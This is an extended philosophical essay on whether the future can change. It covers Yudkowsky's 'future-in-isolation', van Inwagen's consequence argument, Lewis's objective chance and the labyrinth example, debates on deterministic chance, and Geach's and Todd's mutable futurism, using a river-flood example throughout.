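*Timeless Control* imagines someone who rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30, so that at 7:00 they are alive and happy. At 7:30 a critic refuses to give her any credit, arguing that the past can't be altered, so she can no longer have chosen differently and it makes no sense to call her choice free. This is plainly a bad argument. Yudkowsky asks why a single settled future should prevent anyone from choosing freely if a single settled past doesn't mean her choice was unfree.

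This argument works well against somebody who thinks an act is unfree just because there is only one truth about it. Taylor would not accept it. He agrees that people speak of past acts as having once been in their power, but says this only expresses their attitude to the future. A more serious objection is that the rescuer's freedom depends on whether she had an alternative at 6:30. The critic was wrong to look for one at 7:30, but if earlier events had already left her with only one possible choice, the fact that we praise people for past acts does not show that we are right to.

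### Whether anyone could have done otherwise

The Greek sceptic Carneades thought the lazy argument careless and offered another. If everything has prior causes, he said, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Cicero thought this reasoning could not be made tighter. He also separated it from the point about fixed truths. People who say that a true claim about the future cannot become false are only "explaining the meaning of terms", he wrote, whereas an endless chain of causes would take away free will.

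Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument (1983) is the best-known modern relative. It supports incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. Suppose that it is true, and let H be the complete state of the world at some time before anyone was born, L the laws of nature, and A the fact that the engineers open the gates on Wednesday. "N" before a claim means that the claim is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. In a version that Berkovski considers less vulnerable than van Inwagen's own, the argument is:

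1. N(H and L). Nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws.
2. Necessarily, if H and L, then A. This follows from determinism.
3. If nobody has a choice about one thing, and it necessarily implies another, nobody has a choice about the other.
4. So N(A). The engineers had no choice about opening the gates.

In this argument, the engineers are part of physics, in the middle of the causal chain, where Yudkowsky says they belong. The conclusion is that they had no choice because of where the chain began. The argument is also consistent with the gates having made a difference. Therefore, neither Chrysippus's reply nor the corrected diagram refutes it.

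Yudkowsky's point about language affects the first premise. According to Berkovski, van Inwagen defended it by saying that nothing a person does now can change a past fact. But nobody can change any dated event, even one they plainly control, such as whether a lamp is on at 7:02. So this defence gives no more reason to deny us a choice about the distant past than about Saturday. The incompatibilist can easily repair it, because nothing the engineers do makes any difference to what happened before they were born or to the laws of nature. In Yudkowsky's preferred terms, the engineers do not determine the past or the laws, which determine what they do.

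People who think that freedom and determinism are compatible usually question what "having a choice" means. They say the engineers were able to keep the gates shut because the gates would have stayed shut if the engineers had decided to leave them alone. It would have been different if the motors had jammed. Under Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, a different decision would have needed a slightly different past or a small violation of our laws shortly beforehand, but the engineers would not have had to cause either. On this view premise 3 fails, because the engineers can have a choice about the gates without having one about the past or the laws. Incompatibilists answer that this describes what would have followed from a different decision, not whether the engineers could have made one. They think a person must be able to use a real ability with the past and the laws exactly as they are.

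Another answer is that responsibility does not require that sort of ability. Berkovski mentions Fischer's notion of "guidance control", which a person has when her actions come from normal practical reasoning that responds to reasons. The engineers have it if they opened the gates because they understood the danger. Yudkowsky's view seems close to this. He accepts that it is logically impossible for an agent with a definite procedure, facing a definite problem, to decide anything except what she does decide. While she deliberates, she imagines several outcomes and doesn't yet know which are impossible. He claims that she determines the outcome without the ability that incompatibilists ask for. Incompatibilists can agree with this and still deny that it makes her free.

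Epicurus instead denied that everything has prior causes. According to Cicero, he held that atoms sometimes swerve slightly, because he feared that we would otherwise have no freedom. Carneades thought the Epicureans should have dropped the swerve and claimed only that the mind can move voluntarily, without a prior external cause. His objection still has force, since an atom swerving for no reason in an engineer's head does not obviously give the engineer any more choice.

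Even if the consequence argument is sound, the lazy argument still fails, since opening the gates kept the town dry. The consequence argument may threaten deliberation, however, because Taylor holds that people deliberate only about things they believe are in their power. An engineer convinced that it was not up to her whether the gates opened might then be unable to deliberate about opening them. On Yudkowsky's account, she could still deliberate as long as she did not yet know what she would decide and thought that her thinking might affect the answer.

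## Tendencies and chances: facts about the future that do change

On Tuesday, the river was on course to reach the town on Saturday. After the engineers opened the gates on Wednesday, it no longer was. Where the river is heading on a given day is a fact about that day, even though it concerns a later one, so it can change. Yudkowsky's notion of a future-in-isolation describes such changes in a deterministic world. If some events happen by chance, their objective probabilities can also change.

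### The rock on the hill

*Timeless Control* introduces the future-in-isolation with a rock rolling down a hill. If nobody touches the rock, it will reach the bottom, so that is its future-in-isolation. Then somebody stops it halfway and walks away. If nobody touches it now, it will stay where it is, so its future-in-isolation has changed. Its future-in-isolation will change again if somebody else tips the rock over.

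The rock's arrival at the bottom was only the answer to a calculation that starts, as Yudkowsky specifies, from the rock's exact state at one moment. That calculation has a right answer even if nobody does it. The forecaster attempts a rough version of it when she reads her gauge.

Suppose we calculate what will happen to the town from the water, the valley and the dam, leaving out the engineers. From Sunday night until Wednesday, the result is that the town will flood on Saturday. Once the gates are open, the result is that it will stay dry, and each result is correct for the day it is calculated.

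The answer can change for the river but not for the whole world. Let F(s, n) be the state that a system in state s will reach after n days if the laws are deterministic and nothing disturbs it. If s is the system's state on Monday, then

F(F(s, 1), 4) = F(s, 5)

A single calculation from Monday to Saturday must give the same result as letting the system develop undisturbed until Tuesday and starting a new calculation from there. The result changes only if something from outside disturbs the system, and nothing is outside the whole world. *Timeless Control* argues that even if free will could act on physics from outside, as some people hope, the two would form a larger system with nothing outside it.

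### Where to draw the boundary

A commenter on the essay asked whether the planet was part of the isolated system. If nothing outside the rock and the hill acted on them, there would be no gravity and the rock would not roll. Another commenter suggested that we would include gravity in the calculation but not the Earth. "Isolation" therefore has to mean leaving out certain kinds of interference while keeping the usual background influences, and somebody has to choose what to leave out. If the calculation for the river leaves out all weather from beyond the valley, it may show the town staying dry while a storm is plainly coming over the hills.

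The future-in-isolation also depends on whether the boundary includes the people who act. Suppose the engineers opened the gates only because they had watched the river rise, and nothing from outside the valley affected them or the water. If the laws are deterministic, then all week the future-in-isolation of the river and engineers together included a dry Saturday. Until Wednesday, the future-in-isolation of the river without the engineers included a flood. Both claims can be true because they are about different parts of the world. When the neighbours say that the town was in danger, they presumably mean that the river would have flooded it if nobody had stepped in. They choose which part of the world to ask about, but their opinions don't affect the answer.

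Yudkowsky considers Mary, who exercises self-control. If she interacts only with herself, her future-in-isolation does not change. He thinks she probably feels that she is changing her future, because her prediction about herself changes. His diagnosis that people confuse the map with the territory fits this case well. But we could also draw a boundary inside Mary, between her anger and the rest of her. If she is about to shout at a colleague and counts to ten instead, her anger was leading towards shouting and then no longer was. Minds may not divide so neatly, but this seems to be what people mean by "getting a grip on themselves".

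A system that contains its own safety device is a harder case, because the device can prevent an outcome without changing the system's future-in-isolation. Suppose the dam has an automatic gate that opens when the water lifts a float to a certain mark. If the gate is inside the system's boundary, the river's future-in-isolation is a dry Saturday both before and after the gate opens. Yet the gate prevents a flood, because the town would have flooded without it.

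To describe what the automatic gate contributes, we have to put it outside the boundary and decide what to imagine in its place. If we imagine a gate that has rusted shut, the town floods, but if we imagine an open hole in the dam, the town may not flood. A future-in-isolation is therefore a kind of counterfactual, and as with any counterfactual, we have to decide what to keep the same. People rarely say that a thermostat saved the house from freezing last night, perhaps because they count the thermostat as part of the house and so don't imagine the house without it.

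### Lewis's labyrinth

If some events happen by chance, even the exact state of a system gives only probabilities for what comes later. These can change without any interference from outside. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), imagines somebody who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork to decide which way to go. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon changes as she walks:

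| Time | Where she is | Chance of reaching the centre by noon |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | At the entrance | 42% |
| 11:30 | In a region from which the centre is hard to reach | 26% |
| 11:45 | Not far from the centre | 78% |
| 11:49 | At the centre | 100%, from then on |

A chance in this sense does not depend on anyone's beliefs. At 11:30 the walker may feel sure that she is nearly there, but her chance has fallen because she has taken some unlucky turns.

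The fact that she reaches the centre by noon never changes, and neither does the fact that her chance at 11:00 was 42%. Her chance changes in the same way as Yudkowsky's egg, by being different at different times. Lewis points out that people often leave out the time when they state a chance. If somebody says afterwards that she had a 42% chance, they mean her chance when she went in.

Lewis derives a rule for how chances develop. A later chance is the earlier chance conditional on everything that has happened in between. If H is the complete history of the world from 11:00 to 11:30, then

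chance at 11:30 of success = chance at 11:00 of success, given H

The seminar notes *Lewis on chance* propose an analysis with a single set of chances that does not depend on time. The chance of something at a given time is its time-independent chance, conditional on all of history up to that time. On this analysis the underlying probabilities never change, and only the history grows. The chance at a given time still changes, because the history grows through what happens in the world. The walker's chance falls because she took one turn in the labyrinth and not another.

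The coin and the walker are both inside the labyrinth, so her chance can change without anything outside intervening. If the world contains chance events, the chances for the world as a whole can change in the same way. Yudkowsky explains why people speak of changing the future by saying that they picture themselves outside the world. This explanation is limited, because people can correctly say that the chances have changed while counting themselves, and everything else, as parts of the world.

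### Changed chances and changed evidence

Lewis connects chance with belief through what he calls the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C gives a reasonable person's credences before she has any evidence. A is a claim, such as that a coin will land heads at noon, and X is the claim that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any other information that is "admissible" at that time, meaning it affects how strongly she should believe A only by affecting what she should think the chance of A is. So somebody who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 50% in heads, unless she has inadmissible information.

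Suppose a coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That is a good reason to doubt that it is fair. But if somebody is still certain that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, Lewis says that her credence in heads should be 50%. Once the coin has landed and a fairly reliable witness tells her that it was heads, her credence should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a crystal ball that reliably shows the future. Somebody who sees heads in it should not keep her credence at 50% either.

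News about later chances can be inadmissible too. If a friend of the walker learns at 11:00 that her chance will have fallen to 26% by 11:30, he has learned that she is going to take some bad turns. He should no longer have a credence of 42% that she will succeed, although 42% is her chance at 11:00.

People are often unsure what the chance is. Lewis imagines somebody with a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be the weighted average:

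(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

Suppose she then has the coin examined and learns that the chance of heads is 35%. Her credence falls from 62% to 35%, but the chance has been 35% all along.

In the labyrinth, the chance itself falls. If the walker's friend waits outside and can't see in, he can reasonably keep his credence at 42% while her chance drops to 26%. When, at 11:30, somebody tells him exactly where she is, his credence drops too. He can then truly say that her chances have got worse, but they got worse before he heard.

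The forecaster's Tuesday was like examining the coin, and her Wednesday was more like the friend's morning. Her forecast changed on both days, so nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which day the river had changed.

### Chance in a deterministic world

Lewis thought that an ordinary coin toss really is a chance process, partly because air resistance depends on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. But if the world is deterministic, its state at 11:00 already determined how every coin in the labyrinth would land. It is then hard to see how the walker's chance of success could have been 42%, since that state and the laws of nature allowed only success.

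Lewis accepted this conclusion. Asked how chance could be reconciled with determinism, he answered that "it can't be done". Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, agrees that the only chances in a deterministic world are 0 and 1. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out Schaffer's three main arguments before rejecting them:

1. By the Principal Principle, the chance of an event at a given time equals a reasonable person's credence in it, given the laws and all of history so far. In a deterministic world, the laws and history imply either that the event will happen or that it won't, so the credence must be 1 or 0, and so must the chance.
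2. If an event has some chance of happening, there must be a possible world with the same laws and the same history so far in which it does happen. Under determinism, the laws and history allow only one continuation.
3. The laws and history must together imply what the chances are. Deterministic laws don't imply any chances between 0 and 1.

Glynn replies that not all laws belong to fundamental physics. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants, each with one round and one wrinkled version of the gene for pea shape, and one yellow and one green version of the gene for colour. Mendel's laws give a chance of 0.25 that the offspring will have two matching versions of both genes. Those laws don't depend on whether particles behave deterministically. Meteorologists' models also contain probabilistic laws.

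According to Glynn, chances are relative to a level of description. The same event can have a chance of 0 or 1 at the level of particles and 0.25 at the level of genetics. Many different arrangements of particles count as the same pair of pea plants, and they don't all lead to the same offspring. On this view, Schaffer's arguments are correct about the chances given by fundamental physics but don't rule out chances at other levels.

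Schaffer thinks that these other probabilities only reflect what people don't know, and that Lewis's theory of laws gives reasons to deny that the generalisations behind them are genuine laws. On that theory, the laws belong to whichever system of truths best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens. Glynn answers that including Mendel's laws makes a system much more informative, since the laws of particles tend not to describe genes as such.

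In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow thinks that part of this dispute may be about the word "chance". Somebody who agrees with Schaffer can accept nearly everything Glynn says about peas but call the 0.25 an "epistemic probability". The remaining question is whether such probabilities describe the world or people's ignorance of it. A coin-tossing machine built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues makes it look as if they describe ignorance. The machine controls the toss so precisely that a coin placed heads up lands heads up. A person's toss might begin in exactly the same way, and the only obvious difference is that nobody knows how that coin will land.

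A loaded die suggests the opposite. A casino could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew the die was loaded, because whether a die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed.

Gallow concludes that these probabilities depend on both, and illustrates this with a roulette wheel. The wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, and begins with the pointer at the start of a black one. If it starts at speed V and slows at a constant rate d, it turns through V²/2d degrees before stopping. Black wins if this is between 0 and 10 degrees, red wins if it is between 10 and 20, and so on. Since the distance depends on the square of the speed, the bands of speed that lead to each colour get narrower as the speed increases. At high speeds, a tiny difference in the croupier's push can change the result. Almost any reasonable probability distribution over starting speeds therefore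 gives black a probability close to one half.

Some ways of spreading probability over the speeds of the croupier's push don't give this result, because somebody could put nearly all the probability on speeds that lead to black. Gallow rules this out by using only the credences that a reasonable person could start with. So the chance of black depends partly on the wheel and partly on what it is reasonable to believe about the push. If somebody secretly painted most of the red pockets black, the chance of black would go up without anybody's opinion changing.

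If Schaffer is right and the world is deterministic, no chance ever changes. The walker's chance was 100% when she went in, and the chance of a flood on Saturday was zero all week. Only the river's future-in-isolation changed on Wednesday. If Glynn or Gallow is right, the chance of a flood could also have fallen on Wednesday.

### What "likely" leaves out

The commenter on *Timeless Control* equated a changed future with a change in what is likely, and was largely right about Wednesday. The neighbours can agree without also accepting the commenter's claim that the future doesn't exist yet, because the walker's chance falls from 42% to 26% whether or not noon already exists.

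But the comment oversimplifies what people mean. When a lottery machine draws somebody else's number, a ticket holder's chance of winning drops from almost zero to zero, but he would hardly say that the future had changed. People seem to say this mainly when they had been expecting or dreading something and no longer have reason to. Some people also mean more than a change in likelihood. They insist that the town really was going to flood, which is closer to the view Geach defends with an example about an aeroplane.

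Yudkowsky's talk of maps can mislead people too, because the river on Wednesday is as much a part of the territory as the river on Saturday. If somebody tells the engineers that only a prediction has changed, they may conclude that opening the gates achieved nothing. Yudkowsky does not believe that, since he writes in *Timeless Control* that people can change "what would have happened, from one time to another". It would be more accurate to tell them that the river is no longer heading for the town.

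## The argument that the future itself can change

Peter Geach, a British philosopher and logician, thought that people can literally change the future and often do. In *Providence and Evil* (1977) he describes an aeroplane that was going to crash into the sea, drowning a hundred men, until the pilot's quick action saved it. On his view, the engineers also changed the river town's future, because it was true on Monday that the town would flood on Saturday, but false by Wednesday night.

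Todd (2016), in *On Behalf of a Mutable Future*, uses the name "mutable futurism" for the view that the future itself can change. He argues that philosophers have been wrong to ignore this view, but he doesn't claim to prove it. Apart from Geach, he knew of only one philosopher who had defended it.

### What mutable futurism claims

Let t1, t3 and t10 be three successive times. According to mutable futurism, it can be true at t1 that an event X will happen at t10, but false at t3 that it will, because something has intervened. X then does not happen. A claim can also change from false to true. If a flood was going to happen on Saturday but no longer is, the claim that Saturday will be dry becomes true.

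On the standard view, a claim of this kind never changes its truth value before t10. On open-future views, which many readers find in Aristotle, it is not true that X will happen until something settles that it will. For example, as candidates drop out of an election, it may become settled that a particular candidate will win. From then on, it is true that she will win, and it can't stop being true.

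| View | Can "X will happen at t10" become true before t10? | Can it stop being true before t10? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | No | No |
| Open-future views | Yes | No |
| Mutable futurism | Yes | Yes |

Only a mutable futurist can say at t20 both that it was true at t1 that X would happen at t10 and that X did not happen at t10.

Mutable futurists think that what is going to happen can change. This passes Russell's test for change, because the same claim about Saturday can be true on Tuesday and false on Thursday. They do not mean that a flooded Saturday lies ahead in the block universe and then dries out. They deny that future things exist at all, and Geach called "future-land" a region of fairytale. They also reject an assumption that Yudkowsky and Lewis share, that a single unchanging fact about Saturday makes every claim about it true or false.

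J. J. C. Smart made the same assumption. If a man decides to have coffee tomorrow instead of his usual tea, Smart wrote, he has not changed the future, because whatever he brings about is the future, "and nothing else is, or ever was". Geach replied that Smart had merely asserted the last few words. Once the man decides, he is going to have coffee, but that doesn't show that he was going to have it before he decided. Todd's earlier paper, *Geachianism* (2011), traces the quarrel to a disagreement about whether claims with "was" and "will" can all be restated without tenses, as Smart thought and Geach denied. Telling Geach that Saturday simply is dry would therefore beg the question, but Geach also needs his own reason to think that anything else was ever going to happen.

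### Geach's argument from prevention

His reason is that people prevent things. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The pilot prevented a crash.
2. People can prevent only what was going to happen.
3. So before the pilot acted, the plane was going to crash.
4. If something is going to happen, it will happen.
5. So before he acted it was true that the plane would crash, and afterwards it was false.

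Geach regards premise 2 as a truism. Countless things fail to happen without anybody preventing them, and he thinks they differ from prevented events in that they were never going to happen. He mentions a schoolboy's essay which concluded that pins save millions of lives a year because people don't swallow them. Geach thinks this sounds absurd because we wouldn't normally say that those millions were going to die.

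Premise 4 looks more doubtful. In English, "was going to" often reports a plan or a tendency. "I was going to phone you" is true if I meant to, and nobody takes it as evidence that the future changed. "The plane was going to crash" sounds fine, but "it was true that the plane would crash at noon, though it didn't" sounds like a contradiction. Geach published a version of the argument in 1973, and McGrath (1973) replied a few months later in *Professor Geach and the future*. He agreed with Geach that the future is not yet definite, but objected that "not everything that was going to happen eventually did happen" can mean several things.

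Todd accepts that "will" and "going to" are not always interchangeable. "We will change your oil in Madera" on a billboard is an offer, while "We are going to change your oil in Madera" sounds like a threat. But he thinks the two phrases are equivalent whenever "will" is used to make a prediction rather than an offer. That is plausible in the present tense, since it would be very odd to say the plane is going to crash but won't. The equivalence is more doubtful in the past tense. In *Geachianism*, Todd admits that he may be cheating by asking what "was going to" happen instead of what "would" happen, though he thinks a defender may rely on the equivalence at this stage.

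An opponent can try to explain the difference by saying that the plane was going to crash unless somebody prevented it. Geach answers that this is circular, because we must already understand "going to happen" to understand "prevent". His opponents therefore need to explain one of these ideas without using the other.

### Kvanvig's analysis of prevention

Jonathan Kvanvig tried to do this in 1986 by explaining prevention with a counterfactual. In Todd's slightly more general version, one event Y prevents another event X if:

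- Y is causally sufficient for X not to happen, and
- if Y had not happened, X would have happened.

The pilot's action was enough to keep the plane out of the sea, and without it the plane would have crashed. So he prevented a crash, which doesn't require that it was ever true that the plane would crash.

Todd first objects that this analysis implies too many preventions. Last night, nearly everybody in Los Angeles went to bed at about the usual time. If they had stayed up, drowsy drivers would have caused more car crashes today, and irritable people would have gotten into more fights. So the analysis implies that the residents prevented many crashes and fights by going to bed. Todd thinks it is more natural to deny this, and that Geach can explain why by saying that the crashes and fights were never going to happen.

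He concedes that the case is not decisive. Kvanvig could accept that the residents prevented the crashes and say the headline is silly because everybody expected them to go to bed. The same headline would be reasonable if half the city had been planning to stay up for a street party and the mayor had cancelled it. Geach himself remarks, when discussing the pins, that what we would normally say does not make something true.

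The other case, which Kenneth Boyce suggested to Todd, concerns a peace treaty. America's adversaries have firmly decided not to launch their nuclear weapons, whether or not President Obama signs the treaty, and their decision settles that there will be no nuclear war. Obama signs, which would also have been enough to ensure peace. But suppose that in the possible worlds most like ours where Obama doesn't sign, he doesn't because John McCain won the election, and McCain launches America's weapons. Then there would have been a war if Obama had not signed. Kvanvig's analysis therefore implies that Obama prevented a war, even though no war was going to happen.

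This case works only if we reason backwards from the missing signature to a different election. Todd admits that such reasoning is controversial, and Lewis's rule for counterfactuals doesn't ordinarily allow it. Under that rule, Obama changes his mind shortly before the signing. He is still president, the adversaries still don't launch, and there is no war. Kvanvig's analysis then gives the right answer.

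A more ordinary case is harder for him. I catch a ball flying towards a window, but if I had missed it, you would have caught it. The window would have survived without my catch, so according to the analysis I didn't prevent it from breaking, though many people would say I did. But Geach has the same difficulty, because with you standing behind me it is not clear that the window was ever going to break.

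*Geachianism* also considers a counterexample to Geach's premise 2. Jones falls from the top of a skyscraper and lands in a safety net that has been there all along. The net seems to have prevented his death, although he was never going to die. Todd replies that Geach was explaining how one event prevents another, and a net is not an event. If we count "the net's being there" as an event, we must also say that the steel braces in New York's skyscrapers prevented millions of deaths today.

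That reply does not cover the dam's automatic gate, because the gate's opening is an event. If the gate was working, the town was never going to flood, but the gate still prevented a flood when it opened. The pilot may be like the gate. Suppose that, given his training and the alarm in the cockpit, he was bound to pull up in time. Then it was never true that the plane would crash, but he still prevented a crash. If premise 2 meant what Geach needs it to mean, nobody could prevent anything that earlier events had ruled out, and in a deterministic world nobody could prevent anything at all.

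### Where the aeroplane was heading

Yudkowsky's notion of a future-in-isolation suggests another way out of Geach's circle. On this reading, "the plane was going to crash" describes the plane's course, leaving out anything new the pilot did, and that course led into the sea until he pulled up.

This explanation does not use the concept of prevention, so we can use it to explain prevention without circularity. Someone prevents an event if part of the world was heading for it and that person stops the event by acting on that part from outside.

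Geach could answer that the account is still circular, because we would leave out the pilot rather than the wind only if we already thought he might prevent the crash. But we leave out the pilot to find out what difference he made. We could instead leave out the wind to find out what difference it made, and neither question requires the idea of prevention. As with the automatic gate, we have to choose what to imagine in the pilot's place, which makes the notion vague but not circular.

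The reading also gives sensible answers in Todd's two cases. If we leave out Obama's signature and keep everything else as it was that morning, the adversaries still don't launch. In the Los Angeles case, the answer depends on what we imagine in place of last night's bedtimes. If we imagine people's usual bedtimes, the city was never heading for the extra crashes.

Geach might object instead that a frightened passenger who cries "We're going to crash!" is making a plain prediction, not describing what will happen if the pilot does nothing. He thought that adding "actually" to "what will happen" had no more logical force than thumping the table. He seems right about what the passenger means, but her prediction can have been reasonable and still wrong. After they land, she can truly say "we were going to crash" because the plane was heading for the sea. She doesn't have to claim that her prediction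 was true when she made it.

It is also unclear what Geach thought makes it true that something is going to happen. According to *Geachianism*, everyone who had commented on his view took him to mean that things now tend towards it. If that is all he meant, he and Yudkowsky agree that the plane stopped heading for the sea and differ only on whether to call this a change in the future.

Todd also mentions the possibility that it may simply be a basic fact that something is going to happen, with nothing else making it so. That would be a real disagreement with Yudkowsky, but the plane example would be poor evidence for it. Our reasons for thinking the plane was going to crash are its height and speed, which show only where it was heading.

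### Fatalism, foreknowledge and unfinished bread

Todd has three more arguments for mutable futurism. One is that it gives a new answer to the fatalist, who claims that whatever happens was always going to happen, and that nobody can do anything other than what they were always going to do. A mutable futurist can reject both claims. It may not have been true a century ago that today's events were going to happen. And even if it was true then that somebody would write a paper, she could still have changed that by not writing it.

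Philosophers who hold the standard view reply that if she had not written the paper, it would never have been true that she would. Some people find this power over past truths mysterious, since she did not exist a hundred years ago. Todd counts it in favour of mutable futurists that they don't need this power. But the power is less strange than it sounds. If somebody guesses on Monday that Saturday will be dry, a dry Saturday makes the guess right without changing anything that happened on Monday. Mutable futurism also does not help against van Inwagen's consequence argument, which does not depend on earlier truths about what people will do.

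Todd's next argument is about foreknowledge. Someone shopping for an airline ticket would benefit from knowing whether prices are going to fall, and it seems that the more she knew about the future, the better off she would be. The philosopher William Hasker argued that complete foreknowledge would be useless. Suppose Susan asks God which of two men to marry. If God knows that she will marry Kenneth, and exactly how the marriage will go, it is too late to use that knowledge to advise her against marrying him or even to improve the marriage. David Hunt, a critic of Hasker, found it odd that a little foreknowledge would be useful but a lot of it useless. Mutable futurism avoids this puzzle because God can see that Susan is going to have an unhappy marriage and warn her, after which she is no longer going to have one.

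However, knowing what will happen is not enough to give good advice. God also needs to know what would happen if Susan married the other man, or nobody, and that knowledge is useful whether or not the future can change. The forecaster's knowledge of the river on Tuesday was also useful because it told her what would happen if the gates stayed shut. The ticket buyer might even be worse off under mutable futurism, because if it is true today that prices will fall next week, but this can become false tomorrow, she still has to decide whether to risk waiting.

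The last argument concerns the English progressive, the form of the verb in "Mary is baking bread". On a simple account, Mary is baking bread if she is doing things that will result in bread. The usual objection is that she may have been baking bread when the kitchen exploded, even though no bread ever resulted. Linguists have therefore looked for more complicated accounts. David Dowty's 1977 account requires that Mary produces bread in every possible world that shares our history so far and in which things then go on normally. It is difficult to define "normally" in such accounts. A mutable futurist can keep the simple account by saying that there was going to be bread while Mary was baking, and that the explosion changed this.

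But suppose somebody had hidden a time bomb in the kitchen, and nothing was going to stop it. Mary was still baking bread when it went off, though it is hard to believe that there was ever going to be any bread. Similarly, a man can be crossing the street when a bus with failed brakes is already bound to hit him halfway. To rescue the simple account, a mutable futurist would have to say that bread was going to appear if we ignore the bomb. She would then need to explain what we may ignore, which is the problem about normal conditions that she had hoped to avoid.

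### A model of a changing future

Mutable futurism might be true even if these arguments fail, so it matters whether the view is consistent. In *The future ain't what it used to be*, Andreoletti and Spolaore (2021) try to show that it is, though they don't hold the view themselves. In their example, a hiker named Anne sees a stone rolling towards a cliff. She hesitates for a moment, catches it, and then realises that it would have hit Bob, who was walking below. According to a mutable futurist, Bob was going to be hit until Anne intervened.

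They begin by admitting that this makes no sense in an ordinary block universe. The claim is that when one moment is present, Bob will be hit, and when a later moment is present, he will not be hit. In a block with no moving present, the phrase "when a moment is present" has no meaning, so the claim reduces to the contradiction that Bob both will and will not be hit at a certain time.

So they add a moving present and, in their main models, a second time dimension, which other philosophers use to make sense of changing the past. They lean towards a model in which only one complete timeline exists at each moment in this second dimension. As time passes in that dimension, the timeline loses some future events and gains others.

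Their semantics, the rules for when sentences are true, then needs two dates for each claim. One is the day that the claim is about, and the other is the day from whose standpoint we consider it. Number the days of the flood from Monday (1) to Saturday (6), and let p be "the town is flooded". A mutable futurist can say that:

- p is true at (6, 1), which is Saturday from Monday's standpoint.
- p is false at (6, 3), which is Saturday from the standpoint of Wednesday night.
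- p is false at (6, 6), which is Saturday from its own standpoint.

The operator *will*[n] moves the first number forward by n days, and *Will*[n], with a capital letter, moves the second. On Monday, at (1, 1), *will*[5] p is true. On Wednesday night, at (3, 3), *will*[3] p is false. Both statements are about day 6, so the future has changed, without contradiction. A further rule keeps the past fixed: once a day has arrived, it is the same from every later standpoint.

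These rules also contain a claim about Saturday that does not change. *Will*[5] *will*[5] p on Monday and *Will*[3] *will*[3] p on Wednesday both take us to (6, 6). Both are about what Saturday is like once it arrives, and both are false. The forecaster wants to know what Saturday is like once it arrives when she decides whether to order sandbags. Yudkowsky and Lewis mean the same thing by the state of the town on Saturday, so they could accept the model and still maintain that a dated event cannot change.

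Andreoletti and Spolaore note that people who believe in a moving present may not want (6, 6) to be settled on Monday. Under one of their remedies, a claim about later standpoints is true only if it is true however those standpoints might turn out. What Saturday will be like when it arrives is then still open on Monday. A claim about what it will be like may become true but can't go from true to false, just like any claim about the future on open-future views.

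The model requires a lot. Besides the moving present and usually the extra dimension, it needs what the paper calls "bygones", events that really were in the future but never became present. Most people would expect an event five days in the future to be present in five days, and the paper acknowledges that giving this up is hard to accept. It also mentions a simpler version without the extra dimension, in which what will happen differs from one present moment to the next.

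Andreoletti and Spolaore think that bygones should appeal to people who believe that free agents start new chains of causes that nothing earlier made necessary. On this view, ordinary causes were leading to Bob being hit, and Anne's free decision overrode them. But the outcome that ordinary causes would produce if no free agent interfered is just another future-in-isolation. Someone who believes in such free decisions can agree that the stone was heading for Bob and add that it was not yet settled whether Anne would catch it. Andreoletti and Spolaore accept that such a person need not say that Bob was going to be hit.

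### Whether what happens was always going to happen

Many of these disputes turn on a principle that Todd and Brian Rabern call retro-closure. Where φ is any claim, it can be written:

φ → Was_n Will_n φ

Retro-closure is the principle that if something is the case now, then n days ago it was going to be the case n days later. For example, if the town is dry on Saturday, then on Monday it was going to be dry on Saturday. Mutable futurists reject this because they think that on Monday the town was going to flood on Saturday. They also reject the reverse principle, that if something was going to be the case now, then it is the case now. Open-future theorists accept the reverse principle but disagree among themselves about retro-closure.

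In *The Open Future* (2021), Todd rejects retro-closure and argues that all future contingents are false, but he does not defend mutable futurism. A future contingent is a claim that something will happen when causes have not yet settled whether it will. If the engineers will decide by tossing a coin, then on Monday, according to Todd, it is false that the town will flood on Saturday and also false that it will be dry. He already preferred this view in 2016, when he made the case for a mutable future.

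MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, shows that the disagreement depends partly on the meaning of "will". There are two main proposals, where a history is one complete way that things might go:

- On the linear proposal, "it will be the case in n days that φ" is true in a history if φ is true n days later in that same history.
- On the Peircean proposal, it is true only if φ is true n days later in every history that has been the same up to now.

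The linear proposal implies retro-closure, because if we go back five days in a history and then forward five days in the same history, we return to where we started. On the Peircean proposal, when we go back to Monday we must consider every history that was still possible then, including those in which the coin landed the other way and the town flooded. So the town can be dry on Saturday even though it was not true on Monday that it would be dry.

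MacFarlane prefers the linear proposal, but he doesn't think any one history is already the actual one. On his view, the claim about Saturday is neither true nor false on Monday, but people can still say on Saturday that whoever predicted dry weather spoke the truth. On Todd's view, the prediction was false, even though what it predicted has happened. In *Précis of The Open Future*, a set of replies to critics, Todd grants that this is "hard to swallow", but he thinks anyone who believes in an open future has to accept something like it.

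In his defence, he asks us to imagine a God who knows everything that is true. *On The Open Future* gives a short version of the argument. Suppose we ask God today whether he expects a sea battle tomorrow. If the future is open, he doesn't say yes. If a battle then happens and we ask whether he expected it, retro-closure requires him to say that he did, which seems bizarre. MacFarlane replies that God should say nothing when we first ask, because what God believes today may depend on what happens tomorrow. That is also strange, though perhaps no stranger than telling somebody that her prediction came true but was false.

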